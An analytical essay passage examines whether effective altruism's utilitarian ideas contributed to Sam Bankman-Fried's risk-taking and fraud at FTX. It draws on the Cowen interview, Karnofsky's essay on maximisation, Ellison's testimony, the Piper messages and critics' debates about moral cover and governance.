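Cowen asked whether a follower of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," Bankman-Fried replied. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it and keep playing.

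Bankman-Fried stipulated that the two Earths would never interact, since otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway and the value wouldn't really double. He also wondered how anyone could know the odds. Setting those doubts aside, he accepted the bet. Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, invoking the St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin game with an infinite expected payout that hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

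Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. After ten rounds:

expected value: 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 Earths

chance that anything is left: 0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.1%.

After ten rounds, expected value has risen by 22%, and all of that value comes from the one case in about 840 in which there are 1,024 Earths. The eleventh round offers the same odds as the first, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, and the chance of losing everything approaches certainty.

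Wiblin's arguments about money don't rule out this game, because Cowen specified the prize as a doubling of what matters. Anyone who refuses it must either deny that two Earths are worth twice as much as one or give up maximising expected value when everything is at stake. Both options have drawbacks. For example, someone who valued Earths logarithmically would have to refuse the game even with a 99.9999% chance of winning, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

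Bankman-Fried's answer to the hypothetical would alone be weak evidence of how he ran a business, because people accept odd things in philosophical hypotheticals. But Yglesias also heard him apply nearly the same view to his own fortune.

### Recklessness and fraud are separate faults

Yglesias used a hypothetical to separate Bankman-Fried's risk-taking from his crime. A "Probability Fairy" offers Bankman-Fried a double-or-nothing bet with all his money and a 50.00001% chance of winning. He takes it and loses. Although he has deceived nobody, he has wrecked every project he was funding. Fraud doesn't require a taste for risk either, since a cautious embezzler can steal small sums that he is almost certain to get away with.

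Borrowed money connects the two, as a commenter called RobertJones pointed out under Wiblin's correction. Bankruptcy limits a gambler's losses to what he owns, and his creditors bear the rest. Say a trader has $1 billion and secretly adds $9 billion of customers' deposits, then bets it all, double or nothing, with a 45% chance of winning. If he wins, he has $11 billion after repaying the customers, and if he loses, he has nothing, so his expected wealth rises from $1 billion to $4.95 billion. But the trader and his customers together lose $1 billion on average.

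A risk-neutral utilitarian who gave the customers' losses their full weight might well turn this bet down. Someone who takes it on altruistic grounds must also believe something further, such as that his donations would do far more good than the customers could with the same dollars, and he has to deceive the customers. So Wiblin's correction addresses one fault in Bankman-Fried's thinking but not the taking of deposits, as Wiblin made clear. The Forum post *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* blamed the movement's ideas for part of the risk-taking, a smaller charge than blaming them for the fraud.

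### Karnofsky's warning about maximising

Karnofsky had been uneasy about the movement's ideas before the collapse. His earlier essay *Future-proof ethics*, on his blog Cold Takes, had made a form of utilitarianism one of three pillars of the most credible ethics he knew. He had also long believed that critics should focus on the community rather than its ideas, because "the core ideas are just solid". On 2 September 2022, ten weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy, he wrote in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (Karnofsky 2022) that he had changed his mind.

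Karnofsky argued that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless that one thing is exactly right. Effective altruists try to maximise the good, but they can't define or measure it and disagree widely about what it is. Some think it would be better if more people existed in the far future, while others think nearly the opposite. If they maximise their best guess, they risk sacrificing anything important that it leaves out.

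Karnofsky's main example was honesty. He thought it was unclear at best whether utilitarianism tells a fundraiser to be candid or to say whatever gets people to donate to the best charity. Even if only 20% of the movement's utilitarians decided that their theory didn't support honesty, he expected a community "full of deception". At that rate, a random group of five would include at least one of them about two-thirds of the time. Honesty also works better where it is common, so the dishonest minority might give everyone else less reason to be honest.

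Karnofsky anticipated the reply that someone maximising correctly would be trustworthy, because trustworthiness leads to better results. He mostly agreed, but doubted that anyone could make the argument compelling enough to persuade nearly everybody, and a significant minority of holdouts would be enough to do the damage. He added that honesty seemed good in itself as well as useful, and that he would have trouble accepting an argument against it even if the reasoning looked sound. This goes beyond sophisticated consequentialism because it gives honesty weight apart from its results.

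The commenter ThomasW found an older version of the worry in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit allowed that consequentialism might require most people to believe some other moral theory, because they would act better if they did. A few people would keep the evidence of this self-deception in case the substitute theory became disastrous. Spreading a true theory can therefore do harm, and Karnofsky made the same point about the goal of maximising good.

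Karnofsky thought the movement had not already filled up with liars because most of its members were "reasonable, non-fanatical human beings" who wrote like maximisers but lived much like other people, apart from an unusual job and large donations. In his view, their good sense was holding the dangers back, and the ideas themselves offered too little guidance. He called this reliance on good sense fragile in a growing movement.

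### The objection that moderation is the stronger pull

Four days later a commenter, Ardenlk, apparently Arden Koehler, a philosopher who worked at 80,000 Hours, argued that he had the main pressure backwards. Koehler wrote that people want their friends and colleagues to like them, and that most grew up with common-sense morality and want an ordinary family life. They also fear being badly wrong in a way that nobody around them shares, and the movement as a whole wants to seem less weird. Koehler saw only a few weaker forces pushing the other way, such as the wish to look hard-core and the movement's appeal to people who follow arguments wherever they lead. Koehler worried that effective altruists would forget what was valuable about maximising.

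Koehler also suggested that uncertainty about the good makes maximising safer, because people who don't know what is best hedge their bets and try not to alienate anyone who might turn out to be right. Moderation would then be one of the movement's own ideas rather than something its members had to bring in from outside.

Koehler was probably right about the typical member. But Karnofsky's argument requires only that Koehler be wrong about a minority, and the pressures Koehler listed are weakest for someone rich, celebrated and surrounded by employees. Uncertainty restrains only people who feel it, and Bankman-Fried agreed without qualification when Cowen described him as "a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian".

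### What Karnofsky said later

Karnofsky waited before revisiting the essay. On 18 November 2022, in *My takes on the FTX situation will (mostly) be cold, not hot* (Karnofsky, 2022), he said he would wait weeks or months before drawing lessons. He expected to think better after the first rush of emotion, and he didn't want to give quotes to people looking for a juicy story. He admitted he cared about bad press, and said waiting would make it easier to be candid.

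He had begun to talk publicly by January 2023, when he discussed the movement's future on the Vox podcast episode *Can effective altruism be redeemed?* (2023). According to the Forum post *How to reform effective altruism after SBF*, he said on the podcast that doing the most good possible was "a good idea in moderation".

Karnofsky gave fuller reflections on 21 March 2023, in a comment under his November post. He would leave most of the September essay unchanged, but make the section on how the movement avoided the dangers "less reassuring/reassured". He wasn't sure what to do about the problem. He had long wanted to write a detailed intellectual case against "hard-core utilitarianism", though he couldn't promise to do it soon. He thought the movement needed the argument, since effective altruists don't change what they value just because a leader asks them to.

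Karnofsky regretted having treated Bankman-Fried as "not being my responsibility". He also said that before the collapse he had been becoming less cautious in grant-making, partly because people around FTX seemed to be succeeding that way and partly, he suspected, because of peer pressure. By his own account, the moderation he had relied on in September was already weakening.

Karnofsky made his case against hard-core utilitarianism in a conversation with Wiblin, which Wiblin and Harris (2023) published on 31 July 2023 as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. About 39 minutes of it are on that subject. He had hoped to write a detailed version, but he doesn't seem to have done so.

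### Todd's list

Todd wrote a longer list of things he had changed his mind about, most of it in January 2023. He now assumed that more than one in a hundred effective altruists was dangerous, meaning capable and also either reckless or deceptive, and that members were no more trustworthy than other people until they had shown otherwise. Like Koehler, he wasn't convinced that the typical member needed to become more moderate. He worried about the most extreme members, who trust their own unusual views and break norms to act on them, and thought the movement should be less welcoming to proud, gung-ho utilitarians.

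Todd also wanted members to follow a rule against doing anything that seems clearly wrong by common sense, however much good they expect from it. He defended the rule by its effects, arguing that people facing huge stakes deceive themselves and need a clear line. He admitted that the line is hard to draw because it has to be simple and still work in strange cases. Under his wording, the person tempted to break the rule also decides what seems clearly wrong.

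## Did the philosophy invite the fraud?

Critics outside effective altruism asked whether its ideas had helped cause the fraud. They often treated three charges as one: that its doctrine permits fraud, that its ideas attract or embolden people who will commit it, and that its good reputation gave Bankman-Fried moral cover. Each charge needs its own evidence, because a doctrine that forbids fraud can still embolden a reader who ignores the prohibition, and a fraudster can use a philosophy as cover without ever having believed it.

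### What the doctrine permits

The philosopher Jeff Dunn criticized effective altruism's doctrine in the Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means*, written within two weeks of the collapse. He granted that effective altruists don't have to approve of stealing. But he thought that when they advise a graduate to go into finance to donate, they justify the job by what it pays for, and that anyone defending theft for charity would use "the same style of argument".

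That is true, but a parent who works overtime to pay school fees reasons the same way. It matters more whether anything limits the argument. MacAskill and Todd had tried to set limits in 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in June 2017 and revised since. Their default rule is not to take a job for the greater good if the work directly causes significant harm. They also oppose actions within a job that seem very wrong by common sense.

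MacAskill and Todd base the rule against harmful work partly on rights and partly on consequences. They argue that such work damages a person's character and the reputation of their associates, and that people who expect enormous benefits have usually overestimated them. They also appeal to moral uncertainty. In a survey they cite, only 220 of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, so they think it would be rash to act as though it were certainly true.

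The rule has exceptions. MacAskill and Todd write that most ethicists would accept killing one person to save 100,000. From a rough impression of the literature, they say many people think a serious harm becomes permissible when the benefits are about 100 times larger, though a consequentialist might accept 10 times and a stricter moralist might require more than 1,000. Below the threshold, they ask whether the harm is a means to the good end, whether the victims consented, and whether anyone is being exploited.

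Bankman-Fried's conduct at FTX easily fails these tests, because he used customers' money as the means to his ends without their consent. Well before the collapse, the article's standard example of impermissible harm was a banker who commits fraud. The article now also rules out "committing fraud or stealing money" while earning to give, but that entry mentions the charges against Bankman-Fried, so it was written too late to show what the movement taught him.

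The exception for very large benefits is easier to reach than it looks. MacAskill and Todd count a dollar given to a random American as one unit of good, and a dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation as 80. If a thief takes dollars from average Americans and a share *s* of them reaches the charity, the ratio of good to harm is roughly

80 × *s*.

That passes the consequentialist's threshold of 10 once *s* is above 12.5%. It never reaches 100, but it could if the thief thinks protecting humanity's long-term future does far more good than providing malaria nets.

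This sum leaves out most of what the article tells readers to include. Losing one's savings hurts more than a small windfall helps, and the hidden harms may be huge. The article also requires high confidence in the benefits, and advises special caution to anyone who stands to keep money, influence or status. A reader who followed all of this would not have used the deposits, but one who wanted a loophole could apply the ratio and ignore the rest.

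Dunn also raised a version of Mears's objection to Hubinger, that if breaking moral rules is wrong because people find out, anyone confident of keeping a secret can talk himself into breaking them. A belief in rights would answer that objection, but Justin Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, had doubts in *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* about whether the movement's leaders hold one. MacAskill had written that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even for the best outcome, and Weinberg thought any competent philosopher could produce counterexamples "in a heartbeat". He concluded that effective altruism in practice was "something utilitarian-like".

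MacAskill gave a fuller answer in April 2024. He thinks that taking moral uncertainty seriously leads roughly to consequentialism with side constraints, with heavy emphasis on the long-run future. He therefore accepts constraints as a hedge against the chance that utilitarianism is false, but this hedge restrains only people who are unsure about utilitarianism. Suppose a fraud is worth 1 unit if utilitarianism is true and −10 if a theory of rights is true, and that the two scales are comparable, which philosophers dispute. The fraud is then worth 0.5 − 5 = −4.5 to someone who gives utilitarianism a 50% chance, and 0.95 − 0.5 = +0.45 to someone who gives it 95%. Bankman-Fried had told Cowen he was a fairly pure Benthamite, so the hedge would have restrained him less than someone with more doubt.

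### What Bankman-Fried believed

The most direct evidence that Bankman-Fried reasoned this way came from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda when it failed. She testified in October 2023 that he called himself a utilitarian, thought that attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" within utilitarianism didn't work, and cared only about maximising utility. She said this had made her more willing to lie and steal.

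If Ellison was right, Bankman-Fried knew the case for sophisticated consequentialism and rejected it. The writer Erik Hoel had already argued this in *FTX*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel thought it useless for MacAskill to cite old warnings about the need to follow rules, because Bankman-Fried "knew all this stuff and had good arguments on his side". Hoel quoted a 2012 blog post in which Bankman-Fried, still a student, declared himself a utilitarian.

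Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to blame her boss's philosophy. The defence disputed the cooperating witnesses' accounts. But her testimony fits what Bankman-Fried had said in public for years, and what she had written before she had any reason to please prosecutors. In a Tumblr post she later deleted, she endorsed double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage, and called people who refused such bets "lame and not EAs".

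Bankman-Fried's own account is harder to interpret. Days after the bankruptcy, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper messaged him on Twitter about an earlier interview, in which she had asked whether a good cause could justify unethical conduct. She wondered whether he had given her a PR answer. He replied that the "dumb shit" he had said was "not true, not really", and that everyone pretends perception reflects reality. Piper then asked whether "the ethics stuff" was "mostly a front". "Yeah," he wrote, adding that this wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot". He said the worst outcome was to be sketchy and lose, and the best was to win, with question marks in place of the ethics. He also complained, in lines that Futurism reprinted, of a "dumb game" in which people recite the right "shibboleths".

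Many readers, including Weinberg at first, took this as Bankman-Fried's confession that he had faked his altruism. Eden Lin replied in the comments at Daily Nous that the front was Bankman-Fried's answer that one shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good, since Piper had just asked about that answer. On Lin's reading, Bankman-Fried was a sincere utilitarian who had been hiding his contempt for ordinary rules. Weinberg added a note calling this reading plausible.

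Another commenter, Joseph Rachiele, pointed to the earlier interview, in which Bankman-Fried had said that "there is some line" and then that a harmful business would make partners reluctant to work with him. Rachiele argued that Bankman-Fried was withdrawing only the point about partners, since his next message was about misleading perceptions. Lin's reading fits Piper's question better, while Rachiele's fits the reply better. Neither reading makes the messages a confession of fake altruism, which is the explanation the movement would prefer, and Lin's matches the critics' description of Bankman-Fried.

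It is also unclear how candid he was. According to White's *The FTX trial, day eleven*, the prosecution argued that he was probably telling the truth because he thought he was speaking privately. His lawyers called the messages off-the-cuff musings without context, but Judge Kaplan let the jury see them. Piper wrote under the Forum post *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF* that she believed he knew he was on the record. She had explained the rules to him before their May interview, and he had answered an email, sent from her work account, that said she was writing about the conversation. If she was right, he may have been managing his reputation in these messages, even though he mocked reputations in them.

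### Why the conviction doesn't settle his motive

On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the trial judge had stopped him from fully presenting his belief that customers and lenders would lose nothing in the end. According to ABI's summary of the ruling, the Second Circuit held that this belief was immaterial because the government didn't need to prove that he intended anyone to suffer an economic loss. The court added that he had been able to give his version of events anyway.

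Someone who collects $1,000 by promising to keep it in a safe, while planning to bet it on a horse, commits fraud even if he is certain the horse will win, because he got the money by lying about what he would do with it. A founder who did the same would be equally guilty whether he was greedy or utilitarian.

If Bankman-Fried really expected everyone to get their money back, he was treating a lie as harmless so long as his bets paid off, not knowingly sacrificing customers to a greater good. Treating a lie that way is a naive consequentialist's mistake, but plenty of embezzlers with no interest in philosophy make it too.

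### Did the movement make him bolder?

Vipul Naik argued in *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* that the movement's ideas had helped motivate the gambling. He quoted a talk to Stanford's effective altruism group in which Bankman-Fried told students who wanted to earn to give that if their plan had more than a 30% chance of success, they were "almost certainly not being ambitious enough". Bankman-Fried also said that the median outcome of a good plan should be donations of zero or close to it.

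Naik also pointed to *Be more ambitious*, an 80,000 Hours article that used Bankman-Fried as a case study. It told readers to limit their downsides, but the advice Naik quoted covered only risks to the readers themselves, such as missing rent or losing good health. Naik noted that the article did not mention harm to customers, employees, or charities that might come to depend on the reader's donations. This is his best point, because FTX's failure hurt those people and charities. He nevertheless thought the movement encouraged dishonesty less than other groups did.

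His evidence that the movement amplified Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk is stronger than his evidence that it created it. Bankman-Fried was giving the advice at Stanford, not receiving it. He was also already interested in utilitarianism when he met MacAskill, so the movement may mostly have attracted someone who already took risks. Avram Hiller, a commenter at Daily Nous, suspected that utilitarianism appeals to young, foolish and quantitatively minded people, but pointed out that Led Zeppelin appeals to them too.

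The philosopher Eric Schliesser, whom Weinberg quoted, listed harms in which utilitarians had taken part, including coercive eugenics and imperialism. He complained that when utilitarians examine such disasters, they always blame misguided practitioners or the wrong sort of utilitarianism instead of asking whether something in utilitarian thought goes wrong "when applied outside the study". He found this odd in people who judge everything by its consequences, since the effects of spreading a theory are consequences too.

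Weinberg suggested that the public gets "over-the-counter" utilitarianism, without the refinements that philosophers have added. He also wondered whether other theories do any better, since believers in divine command have gone on crusades. Kian Mintz-Woo replied to Schliesser that utilitarians do study the danger whenever they separate the standard of rightness from the method of deciding. That is a fair answer about academic philosophy, but Schliesser was asking what happens to people who learn the standard and ignore the advice about method, and the distinction doesn't help them. Karnofsky had raised nearly the same problem in his essay on maximising, shortly before FTX failed.

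MacAskill conceded part of this in 2024. He still held that people who equate effective altruism with naive utilitarianism are confused, but he admitted that he had emphasised what was distinctive about the movement and treated correcting that confusion as "an afterthought". He said he would now present the movement's ideas in the context of morality as a whole.

A commenter under his post tried to show the movement's influence with numbers. Effective altruists, he wrote, had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds of all time, while founding less than 0.1% of start-ups. If each of the ten largest frauds had an independent 0.1% chance of involving an effective altruist founder, the chance of at least one would be

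1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

That over-representation is weak evidence because the commenter picked the group after seeing the fraud. Every large fraudster belongs to dozens of small groups. Bernie Madoff, for example, once chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange, so former Nasdaq chairmen are even more over-represented. Extending the list to the hundred largest frauds would also cut the movement's share to about 1%, unless the longer list included more cases from the movement. One fraud can't establish a rate, but the commenter also mentioned other crypto crimes in and around the community, and a proper count of those would be better evidence.

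### Losses, greed and missing controls

Traders hid losses long before effective altruism existed. Nick Leeson's hidden losses ruined Barings Bank in 1995, and he wasn't acting on a theory of ethics. One explanation of the FTX fraud doesn't involve philosophy either. In this account, Alameda's lenders wanted their money back, Bankman-Fried took customer deposits to save the firm, and each step made the next one harder to avoid.

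But the need to cover losses can't fully explain how customers' deposits were used. Peter Easton, an accounting professor who traced the money for the prosecution, testified that deposits also went into new investments. White reported that they supplied at least $384 million of the $500 million that went into Anthropic, and at least $493 million of a $551 million stake in a crypto-mining firm. The defence seemed to find an error in one of Easton's charts and said he had left out some of Alameda's assets. Even so, investments on this scale look more like an attempt to expand than a rescue.

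Some of the spending looks like ordinary self-interest. Easton traced a $16.4 million property for Bankman-Fried's parents to money from FTX's investors. The Forum post *Noting an unsubstantiated belief about the FTX disaster* objected that nobody had shown he committed the fraud for the movement's sake, and raised the possibility that he was a conman who had used it. That objection was sound when so little was known about his motives. But the conman theory doesn't easily explain his blog from 2012, when he had no fortune to protect and no bad reputation to repair. He could also have been a sincere utilitarian who liked money and winning.

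MacAskill put most weight on governance. FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer, and he thought that knowing this would have helped far more than pooling opinions about Bankman-Fried's character. He cited Nishad Singh, FTX's director of engineering, who took part in the fraud even though everyone who described him to MacAskill had called him kind, thoughtful and honest. MacAskill concluded that a company needs controls even if its people are good. But Singh's case also fits the critics' view, because a kind and honest man may need a justification before he will go along with a fraud, and Ellison's testimony suggests that Bankman-Fried could offer one.

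The movement may also have made the controls seem less necessary. In *What the collapse of FTX means*, Samo Burja quoted Singh as saying that Alameda "couldn't have taken off without EA", because all of its first employees and funding came from the movement. Dylan Matthews of Vox blamed the movement's culture, which he called "deeply immature and myopic, in a way that enabled Bankman-Fried and Ellison". In *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2022) thought Matthews was right on some important points but wrong about where to go from there. In GISME's *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, the philosophers Táíwò and Stein blamed the power of donors, writing that the movement's political culture "practically invites the most egregious forms of capture by the rich". Donors' power is a better explanation for why nobody confronted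 Bankman-Fried than for why he stole.

### Moral cover and the early warnings

The charge that effective altruism gave Bankman-Fried moral cover doesn't depend on what he believed, and the movement's leaders have largely conceded it. MacAskill wrote that he hates having helped improve Bankman-Fried's reputation at all. He had publicly praised Bankman-Fried for being vegan and driving a Corolla, and had repeated his plan to give away 99% of his wealth. MacAskill knew about the $30 million penthouse, but Singh told him that there was little else suitable in the Bahamas, and Bankman-Fried shared it with nine other people.

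It is unclear how many customers this cover brought FTX. Yudkowsky argued that effective altruists were flattering themselves about their importance to the company, which had spent more on naming rights to one e-sports team, $210 million, than on everything it gave to their movement. Most customers probably heard of FTX through such advertising. But the comparison covers only spending, and a reputation for selflessness can help a man a lot when he asks journalists and politicians to trust him.

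The cover worked inside the movement, even though people there had been warned. TIME reported in March 2023 that colleagues of Bankman-Fried who left Alameda in 2018 had taken ethical concerns to the movement's leaders, including MacAskill. In one document, they wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain", according to a passage from TIME quoted by a commenter on MacAskill's post. They also accused Bankman-Fried of misreporting numbers.

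MacAskill remembered milder complaints. He wrote that the people who left Alameda had called Bankman-Fried reckless, bad at handling conflict and always wanting to double down, and had expected the company to fail. When it made a fortune instead, he concluded that they had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. After the collapse, several of them told him they had thought the same, and some had kept their own money on FTX. One of the managers who resigned checked the agenda for their buyout meeting and found no mention of a missing $4 million that, by some accounts, Bankman-Fried had refused to disclose to investors.

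Another commenter thought it meaningless that former critics had changed their minds, because staying close to FTX meant staying close to its money. That is too strong, since people with savings on the exchange had good reason to fear a fraud. But Alameda's profits were poor evidence of honesty and did not make the complaints about lying any less true. A third commenter estimated in November 2021 that FTX had a 10% annual risk of losing customers' funds, then halved that estimate in March 2022. He was worried about hacks and bad investments and did not predict fraud. He passed several concerns to a colleague, who later forgot most of them.

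MacAskill took 17 months to tell his side. His lawyers advised silence at first, and by March 2023 he had a blog post ready. Investigators hired by Effective Ventures, the charity whose board he sat on, then objected that his account might influence other witnesses. He recalled them saying that publication might bring them close to resigning. The investigators had finished by December, but scheduling delayed his interviews until the following spring. These reasons explain the delay well enough, but the delay left TIME's report unanswered for a year. Wenar (2024), a philosopher writing in Wired, said that the real difference between Bankman-Fried and the movement's philosophers was that he was "now facing accountability".
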